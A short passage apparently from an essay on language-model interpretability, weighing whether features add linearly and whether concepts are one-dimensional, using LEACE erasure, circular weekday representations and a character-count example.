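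The evidence favours Olah's reading of what has been refuted. None of these experiments shows that features fail to add, and several work by adding and subtracting vectors. LEACE also works unchanged, because its theorem doesn't require a concept to have only one direction. Erasing seven unrelated classes can require removing six directions, but two are enough if the class averages lie on a flat circle.

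The one-dimensional claim fails as a universal rule, though weekdays are a weaker counterexample than they first seemed. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the model uses only seven states, we could describe the circle as seven directions that lie in the same plane, but this would leave out the order of the days. Such a description works even less well for the character count, where the model compares two quantities by rotating one curve against another.
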